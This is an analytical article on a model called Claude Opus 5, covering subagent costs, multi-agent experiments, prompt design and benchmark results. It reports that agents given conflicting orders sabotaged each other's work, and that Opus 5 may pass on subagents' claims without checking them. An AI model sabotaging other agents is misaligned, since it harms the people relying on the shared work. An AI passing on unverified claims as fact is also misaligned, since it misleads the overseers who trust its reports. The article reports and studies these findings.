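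Complaints about the model's writing continued after the launch. Anthropic added a Concise output style in August, according to an August 20 report in The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also presented better communication as one of the improvements in Opus 5.5.

### When delegation pays

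Opus 5 hands work to subagents more readily than earlier models. Anthropic says the model coordinates them well and that they rarely overwrite each other's work. But delegating small tasks wastes time and money, because each subagent starts without the main agent's context and may have to reread the same files.

Whether a subagent saves money depends on how long the job and the main conversation are. If an agent with 200,000 tokens of cached history takes 20 turns to search a large set of files, rereading that history each turn costs $2.00 in total. A subagent that starts with 10,000 tokens can do the same search for about $0.26 in comparable costs, including the turn in which the main agent delegates the job. The contents of the files also stay out of the main conversation, which makes every later turn cheaper. Delegating a job of two or three turns saves almost nothing. If the main agent's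 cache expires while the subagent works, rebuilding the cache cancels about two-thirds of the saving on the 20-turn job.

Anthropic suggests instructing the model to delegate only large, independent tasks and not to use subagents to check its own work. In Claude Code and Anthropic's software kit for building agents, developers can also set firm limits on how many subagents run at once and how many levels deep they can create more subagents. The software kit can also cap how much a run spends. Firm limits are safer for unattended runs because they don't depend on the model following an instruction. Older versions of Claude Code lack the caps on subagents, so teams using those versions need to update first.

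#### Anthropic's tests of several agents on one task

For the system card, Anthropic compared single agents with groups on two benchmarks. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

Anthropic tried two types of agent group. In a team, five or ten equal agents worked at the same time and messaged each other. All of them saw the full task, and one acted as lead. In the other type, a lead agent could create any number of subagents and kept working while they ran. These subagents saw only the lead's instructions, so their work depended on how well the lead described the job. Every agent had a limit of one million tokens.

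| | Team of equals | Lead with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp score compared with a single agent | Up to 3.1 points higher | 2.8 points higher |
| BrowseComp speed compared with a single agent | 5.6 times (five agents), 5.9 times (ten) | No exact figure |
| Speed in reaching a ProgramBench score of 0.6 | 2.2 times (five agents) | Smaller improvement |
| Final ProgramBench score | Lower | Highest |

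The ten-agent team scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, compared with about 90.5% for the best single agent, so the team made about a third fewer errors. Most of the gain in speed came from the first five agents. A search that takes one agent an hour would take about 10.7 minutes with five agents and 10.2 with ten. In Anthropic's results, however, costs rose with the number of agents.

Rebuilding a program benefits less from extra agents, probably because the program's parts depend on each other. Five agents reached a score of 0.6 only 2.2 times as fast as one. If all five worked the whole time at the single agent's rate, they used about 2.3 times as many tokens. Anthropic confirms that the groups gained speed by using more tokens, but it does not give the total in its discussion.

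These figures are more useful for comparing the setups than for predicting a bill. Anthropic used a pre-release configuration of Opus 5 without safety classifiers. It calculated times from token counts at fixed speeds plus tool running time, and calculated costs assuming perfect caching. A real group of agents would face rate limits and cache misses.

#### What can go wrong between agents

Opus 5 tends to check its own work but may not check the work of its subagents. Before the launch, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the system card's alignment section with internal records. Mythos 5 pointed to internal reports and early measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it would study groups of agents in future assessments. Developers can ask subagents to return evidence with their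 conclusions, such as test output or the relevant lines of a file.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes other problems. The study covers several Claude models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, but gives no results for Opus 5, so its findings can only suggest what to test in that model.

One experiment asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. All four agents had the same facts favouring the wrong choice, while the decisive facts were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. When a decision depends on information from several places, it is better to collect the facts in one agent's context than to let several agents vote.

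Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In one test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new code branch the same name. A subagent that checks another agent's work may repeat that agent's mistake unless it has something the first agent lacked, such as a test or a list of criteria. This helps reconcile Anthropic's advice against using subagents for double-checking with its praise for pairs of Opus 5 agents in which one writes and the other verifies.

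Software projects were harder to share. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a game. Older models often produced conflicting changes and abandoned them. Opus 4.8 completed most of its changes, but mainly because its agents worked in separate files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were consistently bad.

Groups of agents were better suited to searching for security flaws. A group of 45 coordinating agents running Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so the group's main advantage was that it could choose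 where to search.

Subagents also need compatible goals. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in different languages, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents began sabotaging each other's work, although almost all the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. A lead agent can reduce this risk by giving each subagent a separate area and telling it which other agents are working on related parts.

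### Fewer rules or more

On the day Opus 5 came out, Anthropic advised developers to write shorter, less prescriptive prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

Anthropic found that its instructions to the model often contradicted each other. A single request could tell the model both to leave suitable documentation and to add no comments, and the model had to work out which to follow. The old system prompt told it to write no comments by default, which was wrong for some complex code. The new one tells it to match the style of the surrounding code, so it can decide case by case.

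The other main change is to load information only when the agent needs it, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. A developer limits the project file to a brief description of the project and warnings about things the agent couldn't easily discover. Longer procedures go into skills, which are sets of instructions the agent opens when relevant. For the library-updating agent, the project file might warn that version 4 breaks the payment page, while a skill explains how to test that page. Anthropic moved Claude Code's own instructions for code review and verification into skills.

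Anthropic also advises relying less on examples of how to use a tool, because they can narrow what the model tries. A well-designed tool can guide the model instead. For example, a to-do list that allows only the statuses "pending", "in progress" and "completed" makes its use clear. For specifications, Anthropic suggests detailed material such as a test suite or existing code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives similar advice to simplify, recommending shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome.

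Some users drew the opposite conclusion about Opus 5. Huryn (2026), in *Claude Opus 5: The Best Opus Yet, Once You Heal It*, measured a cut in Claude Code's prompt from 2,686 words to 514 and argued that the model needs more instructions. Huryn wrote a rule each time a failure recurred and had eight sets of rules after two weeks. These include rules to do work without asking permission if it takes little effort and can be undone, to answer a question without changing anything, and never to report a job as done when part of it is missing.

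The two positions are closer than they look, because most of what Anthropic removed told the model how to work, while Huryn's rules mainly define what the user wants and when the model may act. Huryn sums up the approach as "Full freedom about how. None about what." Anthropic also recommends adding rules like Huryn's, and its prompting guide for Opus 5 has sample instructions on scope, delegation and length.

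Neither side has strong evidence for its view of how many rules the model needs. Anthropic's coding evaluations may show whether the code works, but they would probably miss needless questions, or edits made when the user only wanted an explanation. Huryn's evidence is one person's experience, without a controlled comparison. Some of Huryn's rules could also cause new problems. For example, Huryn tells the model to fix anything it finds broken, which is useful for a failed scheduled job but could encourage unrequested changes in a large codebase.

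Anthropic changed Claude Code's `/doctor` command to help users trim their skills and project files. *Focus is the Main Feature*, a user's essay, calls this a surface-level fix for a deeper problem with the model and its tools. Deleting all of these files is risky because they may record preferences and past decisions that the model can't infer. A team can remove general advice first, keep facts about the project, and run the same few tasks before and after each change. Those tasks should include a question that calls for no edits and a small fix in untidy code, since ordinary coding tests can miss unrequested edits and fixes that grow into wider cleanups.

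## Benchmark results on long tasks and their cost

On most benchmarks of long agent tasks in July 2026, Opus 5 clearly outscored Opus 4.8 and matched or beat Fable 5 at a lower cost. On the hardest benchmarks, it still failed more often than it succeeded.

The table gives scores from around the launch. The CursorBench scores come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and the rest come from Anthropic's system card. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest competitor on every test with a published rival score.

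| Benchmark | Run by | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | Harbor | 43.3% | 21.1% | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| CursorBench 3.2 | Cursor | 70.0% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 67.2% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (main set) | Cognition | 53.4% | 46.5% | 53.5% | 47.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Anthropic | 70.6% | 55.7% | 66.1% | 62.6% (OpenAI's figure) |
| AutomationBench | Zapier | 26.0% | 17.0% | 17.4% | 18.1% |
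| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize Foundation | 30.2% | 1.5% | – | 7.8% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | Artificial Analysis | 1861 | 1593 | 1747 | 1736 |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | Artificial Analysis | 1720 | 1346 | 1574 | 1505 |
| ProgramBench (final score) | Anthropic | 93% | 90% | 93% (Mythos 5) | – |

### Coding and technical work

Frontier-Bench has 74 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design. The agent works through a command line, with internet access and a stated time limit, and produces files such as a proof, a database or a 3D model. Terminal-Bench, the project that built the benchmark, checks these files in a separate environment, which prevents many ways of cheating.

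Harbor, which hosts the benchmark, produced the scores in the table. Anthropic also ran the benchmark itself, with a small open-source harness called mini-SWE-agent and five attempts per task. Averaged over all attempts, Opus 5 scored 44.4% at xhigh effort, GPT-5.6 Sol 37.5%, Fable 5 33.7% and Opus 4.8 18.7%. If each attempt either passes or fails, Opus 5 failed about 206 of its 370 attempts.

Safety classifiers complicate the comparison with Fable 5. In Anthropic's run, they blocked requests in 4% of Opus 5's attempts and 26% of Fable 5's, and Opus 4.8 took over those attempts. If the affected Fable 5 attempts scored the same as Opus 4.8's average, the unaffected ones must have averaged about 39%, and the blocks would explain half of Opus 5's 10.7-point lead. If every affected attempt failed, the others must have averaged 45.5%, which would erase the lead. A developer who has to use Fable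 5 with its classifiers on will get roughly its reported score, but that score is a poor measure of the model's own ability.

The benchmark was also unfinished when Opus 5 came out. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026), which uses the name that replaced "Frontier-Bench", labelled the benchmark an alpha version whose tasks would keep changing. A month later, the project removed eight tasks and revised 20 more, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, lists Opus 5 at 42.7% on the old set and 53.9% on the new one. Since the revision also adjusted the time limits and improved the instructions, flaws in the benchmark probably caused some of the July failures.

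Opus 5 gained less on FrontierCode, which penalises changes outside the task. It scored about seven points higher than Opus 4.8 there, but only four points higher on a larger, extended set of tasks (63.6% versus 59.6%).

### Operating other software

In OSWorld 2.0, the agent operates a live Linux desktop by mouse and keyboard and can take up to 500 actions per task. Anthropic ran each Claude model itself, counted first-attempt successes and averaged five runs. Anthropic's launch post says that Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best score at just over a third of the cost.

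Anthropic's percentage is uncertain, because Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 at only 44.33% on the same benchmark, at max effort and with the same 500-step limit. Snorkel reports "binary accuracy", which normally gives no credit for partly completed tasks. Partial credit in Anthropic's version would explain the gap, but Anthropic calls its figure a success rate, which should be just as strict. Opus 5 ranked first on both lists, so its rank is more reliable than either percentage.

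AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, puts the agent in a simulated company with 47 apps, including a customer database and a messaging service. The agent gets one instruction in plain language and has to find the right functions, make dozens of calls that depend on each other, follow the company's written policies and ignore deliberate distractions. It passes only if every record ends up in the correct state. Opus 5 passed 26.0% of the tasks, well ahead of the other models, but about three workflows in four still contained at least one error or omission. A business that ran such workflows unattended would need a way to find these failures.

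ARC-AGI-3 tests learning more than endurance. The agent plays turn-based games without instructions or a stated goal, and must work out the rules and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number humans need, so Opus 5's 30.2% measures efficiency, not the share of games it won. In one game, Opus 5 cleared all eight levels in 294 actions after turning the puzzle into equations. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it reached its score at high effort for $20,700, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% for $25,100. The table has no Fable 5 result, so the widest margin in it is over weaker Claude models and a rival.

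### Office work

GDPval-AA has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, in which the agent uses a command line and a web browser to produce documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis has a judge compare pairs of outputs without knowing which models made them, then converts the results into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points higher should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. By this formula, Opus 5's work should beat Opus 4.8's about 82% of the time and Fable 5's about 66%.

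In AA-Briefcase, the agent works on projects that would take people weeks, with thousands of source files, and produces reports, presentations and spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis grades the work using a checklist of objective criteria and comparisons by a panel of models. It found that Opus 5 gained most in correctness and analysis, while GPT-5.6 Sol's work was still better presented.

Elo ratings rank models but don't measure how good their work is in absolute terms. On AA-Briefcase, raising Opus 5's effort from high to max added 114 Elo points and 71% to the cost. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the model met 56% of the objective criteria at high effort and 58% at max. Most of the extra money therefore went on analysis and presentation that the judges preferred, and the work still missed more than 40% of the criteria at either level.

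### Rebuilding programs over several context windows

ProgramBench is probably the closest of these tests to an unattended run of many hours. The agent has to rebuild programs as large as a database or a video converter without the internet, and hidden tests compare its versions with the originals. Anthropic ran the test in five stages, and at each new stage the agent continued from the existing code with a fresh budget of up to a million tokens. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because, in each of those, even the original program failed more than a tenth of the tests.

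After one stage, Opus 5's programs passed 83% of the tests, compared with 80% for Opus 4.8 and 84% for Mythos 5. After five stages, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both reached 93%, and Opus 4.8 reached 90%. Four more stages raised either Opus model's score by ten points, while switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 raised it by three, so Opus 4.8 scored higher after five stages than Opus 5 did after one. Scores this high left little room for improvement, and the three-point difference after five stages still means that Opus 5's programs failed about 30% fewer tests than Opus 4.8's.

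### Cost per task and the effort curve

Cursor publishes unusually complete figures for cost per task on its benchmark, CursorBench 3.2. The tasks are ambiguous, span several files, and come from real sessions in Cursor's editor. They include finding bugs, editing and reorganising code, planning, and code review, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results. Cursor calculates the average cost from each model's published prices, including cache reads and writes.

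| Effort | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 62.8%, $2.55 | 53.1%, $2.02 | 62.1%, $4.46 |
| medium | 64.3%, $3.29 | 56.1%, $2.81 | 65.2%, $6.80 |
| high | 66.7%, $3.91 | 58.0%, $3.15 | 66.5%, $8.77 |
| xhigh | 69.3%, $7.35 | 59.4%, $4.50 | 68.4%, $11.73 |
| max | 70.0%, $8.23 | 62.3%, $5.77 | 70.5%, $17.32 |

At max effort, Opus 5 scored within half a percentage point of Fable 5 for slightly less than half the cost, as Anthropic claimed. Cursor cautions that small differences may not be meaningful, so the two models performed about equally well.

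At the same effort setting, Opus 5 produced better work than Opus 4.8 but cost between 17% and 63% more per task. At low effort, it scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 did at max effort, for less than half the cost.

Opus 5's bill is higher because it took more steps, 78 compared with 44 for Opus 4.8. At max effort it used fewer tokens per task by Cursor's count, 61,838 compared with 71,411. Even if all of Opus 5's counted tokens were output, they would cost only $1.55 of the $8.23, so Cursor's count must leave out the input. The rest is for input and caching, mainly because the agent rereads its history at every step. Shorter answers would do little to reduce this cost, but fewer steps or earlier compaction would help.

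Each additional point also costs more at higher effort levels. Going from low to high effort added 3.9 points for $1.36, or about $0.35 a point. Going from high to max added 3.3 points for $4.32, or about $1.31 a point. High effort therefore looks like a sensible default for this kind of work, with xhigh for tasks where a failure costs more than a few dollars.

Anthropic's launch post said that Opus 5 scored higher than any other model at a given cost, but only at high effort and above. The claim would be false at medium effort, where Opus 5 scored lower and cost more than GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model that scored 64.9% for $2.89. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, appeared to be an exception even at high effort, because it matched Opus 5's 66.7% for $1.51. But Cursor had accidentally included some of its own code in Grok's training data and doesn't know how much this raised the score.

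#### Other tests have different curves

Higher effort helped more on Frontier-Bench. In Anthropic's own run, Opus 5 scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high, 44.4% at xhigh and about the same at max. High effort used 19% fewer output tokens than xhigh. Office work was similarly sensitive to effort. On GDPval-AA, Opus 5 rated 407 Elo points higher at max than at low, using about eight times as many output tokens. At low effort it rated below Opus 4.8's best, so lowering effort to cut costs, which worked on CursorBench, would reduce quality here.

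On some programming tests, Opus 5 scores lower at the highest effort levels than at high effort. The Decoder reports results from the testing firm Vals AI, in which Opus 5's score on Vibe Code Bench rose from 76.7% at low effort to 89.8% at high, then dropped to about 88% at the two highest levels. Vals AI found that the higher levels produced more complicated solutions, which contained errors more often. FrontierCode scores also fell above high effort, because the model made too many changes.

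Raising the effort level above medium helped least on AutomationBench, where Opus 5 passed 24% of the tasks at medium effort and 26% at max. Medium effort cost $0.89 per task attempted, or $3.71 per workflow completed correctly. The second figure leaves out the cost of finding and repairing failures, which could easily be larger in a real business.

#### How much cheaper than Fable 5

Opus 5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5, but the saving per task varied widely. At max effort, it was 52% on CursorBench and 20% on AA-Briefcase ($17.79 instead of $22.30). On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, it was 26%. Lower effort could increase the saving. On AA-Briefcase at high effort, Opus 5 cost $10.41 per task and still rated 32 points above Fable 5.

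### Completion times

Opus 5 was slow for its time. Artificial Analysis measured 36.2 minutes per AA-Briefcase task at max effort, about 50% longer than Opus 4.8's 24.1 minutes. The main cause was again the number of turns, which rose from 55 to 103. At high effort, Opus 5 took 25.7 minutes, close to Opus 4.8's time at max effort.

Two other tests had similar results. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which uses an older and easier set of command-line tasks, Opus 5 took an average of 12 minutes 33 seconds per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 6 minutes 13 seconds. Their scores were about a point apart, and Opus 5 was slightly cheaper. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, tested Opus 5 and Fable 5 on 21 programming tasks, with 63 runs per model. Opus 5 succeeded in 58 runs and Fable 5 in 57. Opus 5 cost $120 in total, compared with $146 for Fable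 5, but its median run took 9.7 minutes, compared with 6.8 for Fable 5.

The extra minutes matter little for an overnight job. They matter more when a person is waiting, or when a slower run leaves the agent less time to try again before a deadline. According to The Decoder, high effort beat max on Terminal-Bench 2.1 because the model spent longer on each attempt at max and had time for fewer attempts.

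The longest average time here is under 40 minutes, while Anthropic sells Opus 5 for runs that last hours. A high score on these benchmarks is good evidence that the model can handle difficult jobs with many steps, but weaker evidence of how well an agent performs in its tenth hour, after several compactions.

#### METR's time horizons

METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates each agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them, then runs the agent six times on each task. It fits a curve in which the agent's chance of success p falls as the human time t rises, roughly p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply the curve falls.

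A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. METR's tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

As of its 8 May 2026 update, METR's list of estimates extended to Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 5 came out more than two months later. METR was already warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the choice of statistical method matters more when models can do most of the tasks. Correcting one mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. An estimate for Opus 5 from the same tasks would probably have had a very wide margin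 of error.

### What the averages hide

An average score of 50% can mean that an agent always completes the same half of the tasks, or that it completes each task half of the time. In the first case, a development team can learn which tasks to delegate, but in the second it has to check every result.

Most of the launch scores don't separate tasks the agent completes every time from tasks it completes only sometimes, but Toolathlon's do. This benchmark has 108 office, shopping and data tasks that require the agent to choose among more than 600 tools, and Anthropic ran each task three times. Opus 5 averaged 80.6%. It succeeded all three times on 73.1% of the tasks (about 79) and at least once on 87.0% (about 94), so about 15 tasks succeeded only sometimes and 14 always failed. For a job that runs every night, 73.1% is a more useful number than the average, though it is based on only three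 runs per task.

In the Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, an agent receives the client's documents and a short request like one from a law firm partner to a junior lawyer. A typical task has 56 criteria for the finished work. In Anthropic's run, Opus 5 met 93.7% of the criteria but met all of them on only 23.6% of the tasks. On tasks that Harvey keeps private, it met 94.1% of the criteria and completed 11.7% of the tasks in full. A lawyer who reviews a draft may therefore find it nearly finished, but an agent that sends its work to the client without review would usually send something with a defect.

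### How large a step from Opus 4.8

In tests by outside organizations, Opus 5 roughly matched the best models of July. Artificial Analysis, which tested it before release in cooperation with Anthropic, gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index at max effort, compared with 60 for Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56 for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI scored Opus 5 at 159 and Fable 5 at 161 on its own index, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both.

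Whether the gain over Opus 4.8 was a "step change" depends on the kind of work:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 1.5% | 30.2% | +28.7 |
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | 21.1% | 43.3% | +22.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 55.7% | 70.6% | +14.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (113 long programming tasks) | 59.0% | 68.8% | +9.8 |
| AutomationBench | 17.0% | 26.0% | +9.0 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (main set) | 46.5% | 53.4% | +6.9 |
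| MCP Atlas (work across connected services) | 82.2% | 85.8% | +3.6 |
| ProgramBench | 90% | 93% | +3 |
| Toolathlon | 79.9% | 80.6% | +0.7 |
| OfficeQA Pro (questions on US Treasury documents) | 66.2% | 66.9% | +0.7 |

The phrase fits the results at the top of the table. Opus 5 roughly doubled its predecessor's score on Frontier-Bench and improved greatly at learning unfamiliar environments and operating a desktop. It also gained 374 points on AA-Briefcase. These tasks require the agent to find its own method, try it and respond to what happens, which suits a model that builds its own tools and checks.

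The phrase is an exaggeration for the results further down. High starting scores explain some of the small gains, such as the one on ProgramBench, but not the one on OfficeQA Pro, where both models missed about a third of the answers. That test mainly requires finding the right table among many documents and calculating accurately. A team whose agent does mostly this kind of work would have gained little from the upgrade.

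Longer tasks didn't always show larger gains either. The improvement was small on ProgramBench, where a task can run through five context windows, while AutomationBench tasks involve dozens of calls and their pass rate rose by half. Opus 5 also didn't improve on Fable 5 in several kinds of programming. It scored slightly lower on FrontierCode and DeepSWE, and GPT-5.6 Sol led DeepSWE with 72.7%.

### Scores since July

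Opus 5's lead lasted only weeks. The revised version of Frontier-Bench, Terminal-Bench 4.0, gives the clearest view of what followed because it covers models from before and after Opus 5. Snorkel AI lists these results for the full set of 66 tasks:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Tasks solved | Cost of full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 64.8% | $4,700 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 58.2% | $600 |
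| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 57.9% | $6,200 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 53.9% | $6,100 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 44.5% | $7,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 37.3% | $2,500 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 23.6% | $6,500 |

Opus 5 still scored much higher than Opus 4.8 on the revised tasks, and was still slightly cheaper to run. But within ten weeks of Opus 5's release, GPT-6.1 Sol was solving more of the tasks at a tenth of the cost. More recent models have raised the top score a little further. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same tasks with updated checks, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page shows Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tied at 65.8%. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which combines models from Anthropic and OpenAI, is ahead of them at 71.2%.

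Cursor made its benchmark harder in the autumn by adding longer tasks, such as managing jobs and investigating problems. Cursor reports that Opus 5 scored 46.6% at max effort on this version, CursorBench 4.0, compared with 70.0% on the July tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 56.0% at high effort for $3.97 per task, a third of the $11.95 that Opus 5 cost at max. The small Haiku 5.5 also scored higher than Opus 5, with 48.4% at max effort for $1.12 per task.

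By December, Cursor had dropped Opus 5 from the list. Gemini 4 Neon leads version 4.1 with 65.4% at $10.67 per task. Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% for $48.11 at max effort and 53.4% for $4.26 at low effort. Opus 5.5 scores 58.1% for $11.88.

Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index in July and scores 44 on the current version. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests to the index in October and upgraded three others. The current version is also much more demanding to run. Opus 5 at max effort now averages $11.82 and 25.5 minutes per task, about twice the median time for models in its price range.

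## Reports from coding and business users

Benchmarks use prepared tasks, so they don't show how Opus 5 performs in a company's own work. Anthropic's main evidence on this is 24 quotations from early-access customers in its launch post. All are favourable, and about a third include figures.

Anthropic chose both the testers and the quotations. Its *Behind the model launch*, about the earlier Opus 4.6, describes a short testing period in which customers tell the company what works and what doesn't, but the launch post for Opus 5 includes only positive feedback.

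Many of these customers also sell products built on Claude. Anthropic has published case studies of two of them, Lovable, which builds apps from users' descriptions, and Box, which manages companies' documents. Box's agent divides its work between Sonnet and Opus models, according to its case study. Such firms have good reason to test a model carefully, because their own customers will notice if it fails, but little incentive to criticise a supplier in its own announcement.

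Some testers published their own reviews on launch day, and these were more mixed. Shipper and Parrott (2026) called Opus 5 "a hard model to love" in *Vibe Check*, after a week's use at Every, a newsletter and software company. CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) recommended it for writing code but not as the only code reviewer.

### What early customers measured

The table gives the main figures from customers in Anthropic's launch post.

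| Customer | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable | 22% better on its hardest agent coding tasks, with less variation between runs | Opus 4.7 |
| Box | 8% better overall, 11% on data analysis, 17% on due diligence | Opus 4.8 |
| Zapier | 100% on one customer-retention workflow | Earlier models, which failed it |
| A firm with financial-modelling tasks | 9 points more accurate, a third fewer turns and tool calls, 60% less time | Opus 4.8 |
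| A legal software company | Similar quality with 26% fewer tokens | Opus 4.8 at max effort |
| A firm that marks up contracts | Nearly double the score on first edits | Opus 4.8 |
| A firm with a trading benchmark | Better answers with about a seventh of the reasoning tokens | Opus 4.8 |

Lovable's claim about consistency matters most for unattended work. MarketScale's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the report of "far less variance run to run" to Lovable's co-founder Fabian Hedin. The financial-modelling firm also found that its worst results had improved, but neither company gives the spread of its results.

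Public data show a smaller improvement. On Toolathlon, which tests work with many tools, Opus 5 completed 73.1% of tasks in all three attempts. Opus 4.8 completed 71.3%, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*. The difference is about two tasks out of 108. Lovable measured its 22% gain against Opus 4.7, so part of it may have come with Opus 4.8.

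Box has published more about its method than most launch customers. It explains in *Anthropic's Opus 4.8 advances enterprise content use cases* that its agent has to find documents, extract information and produce structured output. Box ran each task five times and used the same agent framework for both models.

Box's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sets a new bar for enterprise content intelligence* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 76% on data analysis and 74% on due diligence, while Fable 5 scored 80% and 77%. If the gains Box reports for Opus 5 are relative to those Opus 4.8 scores, Opus 5 would score about 84% and 87%. That would put it ahead of Fable 5, as it is on public tests of office work, although Box may have changed its tasks since the earlier results.

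Zapier's 100% result applies only to a job that its chief executive, Wade Foster, described. The agent read a workbook of customer accounts, flagged those at risk of leaving, alerted the right employees and wrote a summary. On Zapier's full benchmark, Opus 5 passed 26% of the tasks.

The claims of fewer turns and less time conflict with the independent tests, in which Opus 5 took many more steps than Opus 4.8. Both may be right, because a better choice of formula can shorten work on a financial model, while an open-ended project gives Opus 5 more to explore and check. Developers therefore have reason to expect savings only on tasks like those these firms tested.

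The legal software company is Harvey (2026), which published the same 26% figure on its own site. It compared Opus 5 at lower effort with Opus 4.8 at max effort, so some of the saving comes from the change of setting, though a customer who gets the same quality at the lower setting still saves money.

Opus 5 fully completed 11.7% of the tasks on Harvey's legal benchmark, which Harvey called a meaningful step up from earlier Opus models. Ding (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Launches, Sets New Legal AI Benchmarks*, gives 10.4% for Opus 4.8 and 7.1% for Opus 4.7, and Harvey reported 13.3% for Fable 5 in June. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 is 1.3 percentage points, which would be one or two tasks on a set the size of the private one described in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), which has 120 such tasks.

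Several customers described Opus 5 checking its own work, but none measured this or reported how many errors it missed. One watched it open its web pages at desktop and phone widths, where it found a product hidden low on the phone screen and a checkout button off the edge. It fixed both before finishing. Another customer uses it to monitor live services. The agent flagged a possible fault, checked again and found the signal was harmless, then corrected its memory and stopped the monitoring queries it no longer needed. A genomics customer reported that it cross-checked results by independent methods. These accounts are more convincing together because they come from unrelated kinds of work.

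### CodeRabbit's code review test

CodeRabbit's product reads proposed code changes and comments on possible bugs. The company tested Opus 5 on about 100 error patterns from confirmed bugs in open-source projects. It ran three configurations three times each: a "junior reviewer" profile at medium effort and a "senior reviewer" profile at high and xhigh effort. It then compared the averages with results from three runs of the mix of models in its commercial product.

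CodeRabbit counted the comments that remained after its software had verified them, removed duplicates and applied filters, so the results reflect what a customer would see. It separated actionable comments, where the reviewer is confident enough to call for a change, from low-confidence remarks such as nitpicks.

| Measure | Opus 5 at xhigh | Production mix |
|---|---|---|
| Known issues caught | 55.2% | 61.1% |
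| Actionable comments that hit their target issue | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| All comments that hit their target issue | 28.6% | 32.8% |

Opus 5 also produced about four times as many nitpicks as the production mix, so a developer who read every comment would spend more time on remarks of little value. Its actionable comments were more often accurate, but it would miss about 45 of every 100 known bugs, compared with about 39 for the mix.

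CodeRabbit based the 39.3% score on hits on its list of known issues, so a correct comment about some other problem would presumably count as a miss.

More effort did not consistently help. The junior configuration at medium effort found the most issues when CodeRabbit counted every kind of comment, but it produced 110 nitpicks, and only 26.4% of its comments hit their target. The xhigh configuration was more selective. The junior and senior configurations also differed in profile, so the test doesn't show how much of that difference effort caused.

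Opus 5 was best at finding configuration errors and code-quality problems. It was weaker on logic errors, API misuse and race conditions (bugs that depend on the timing of two operations). This is a serious drawback for automatic approval, because code with these bugs can look tidy and pass simple tests.

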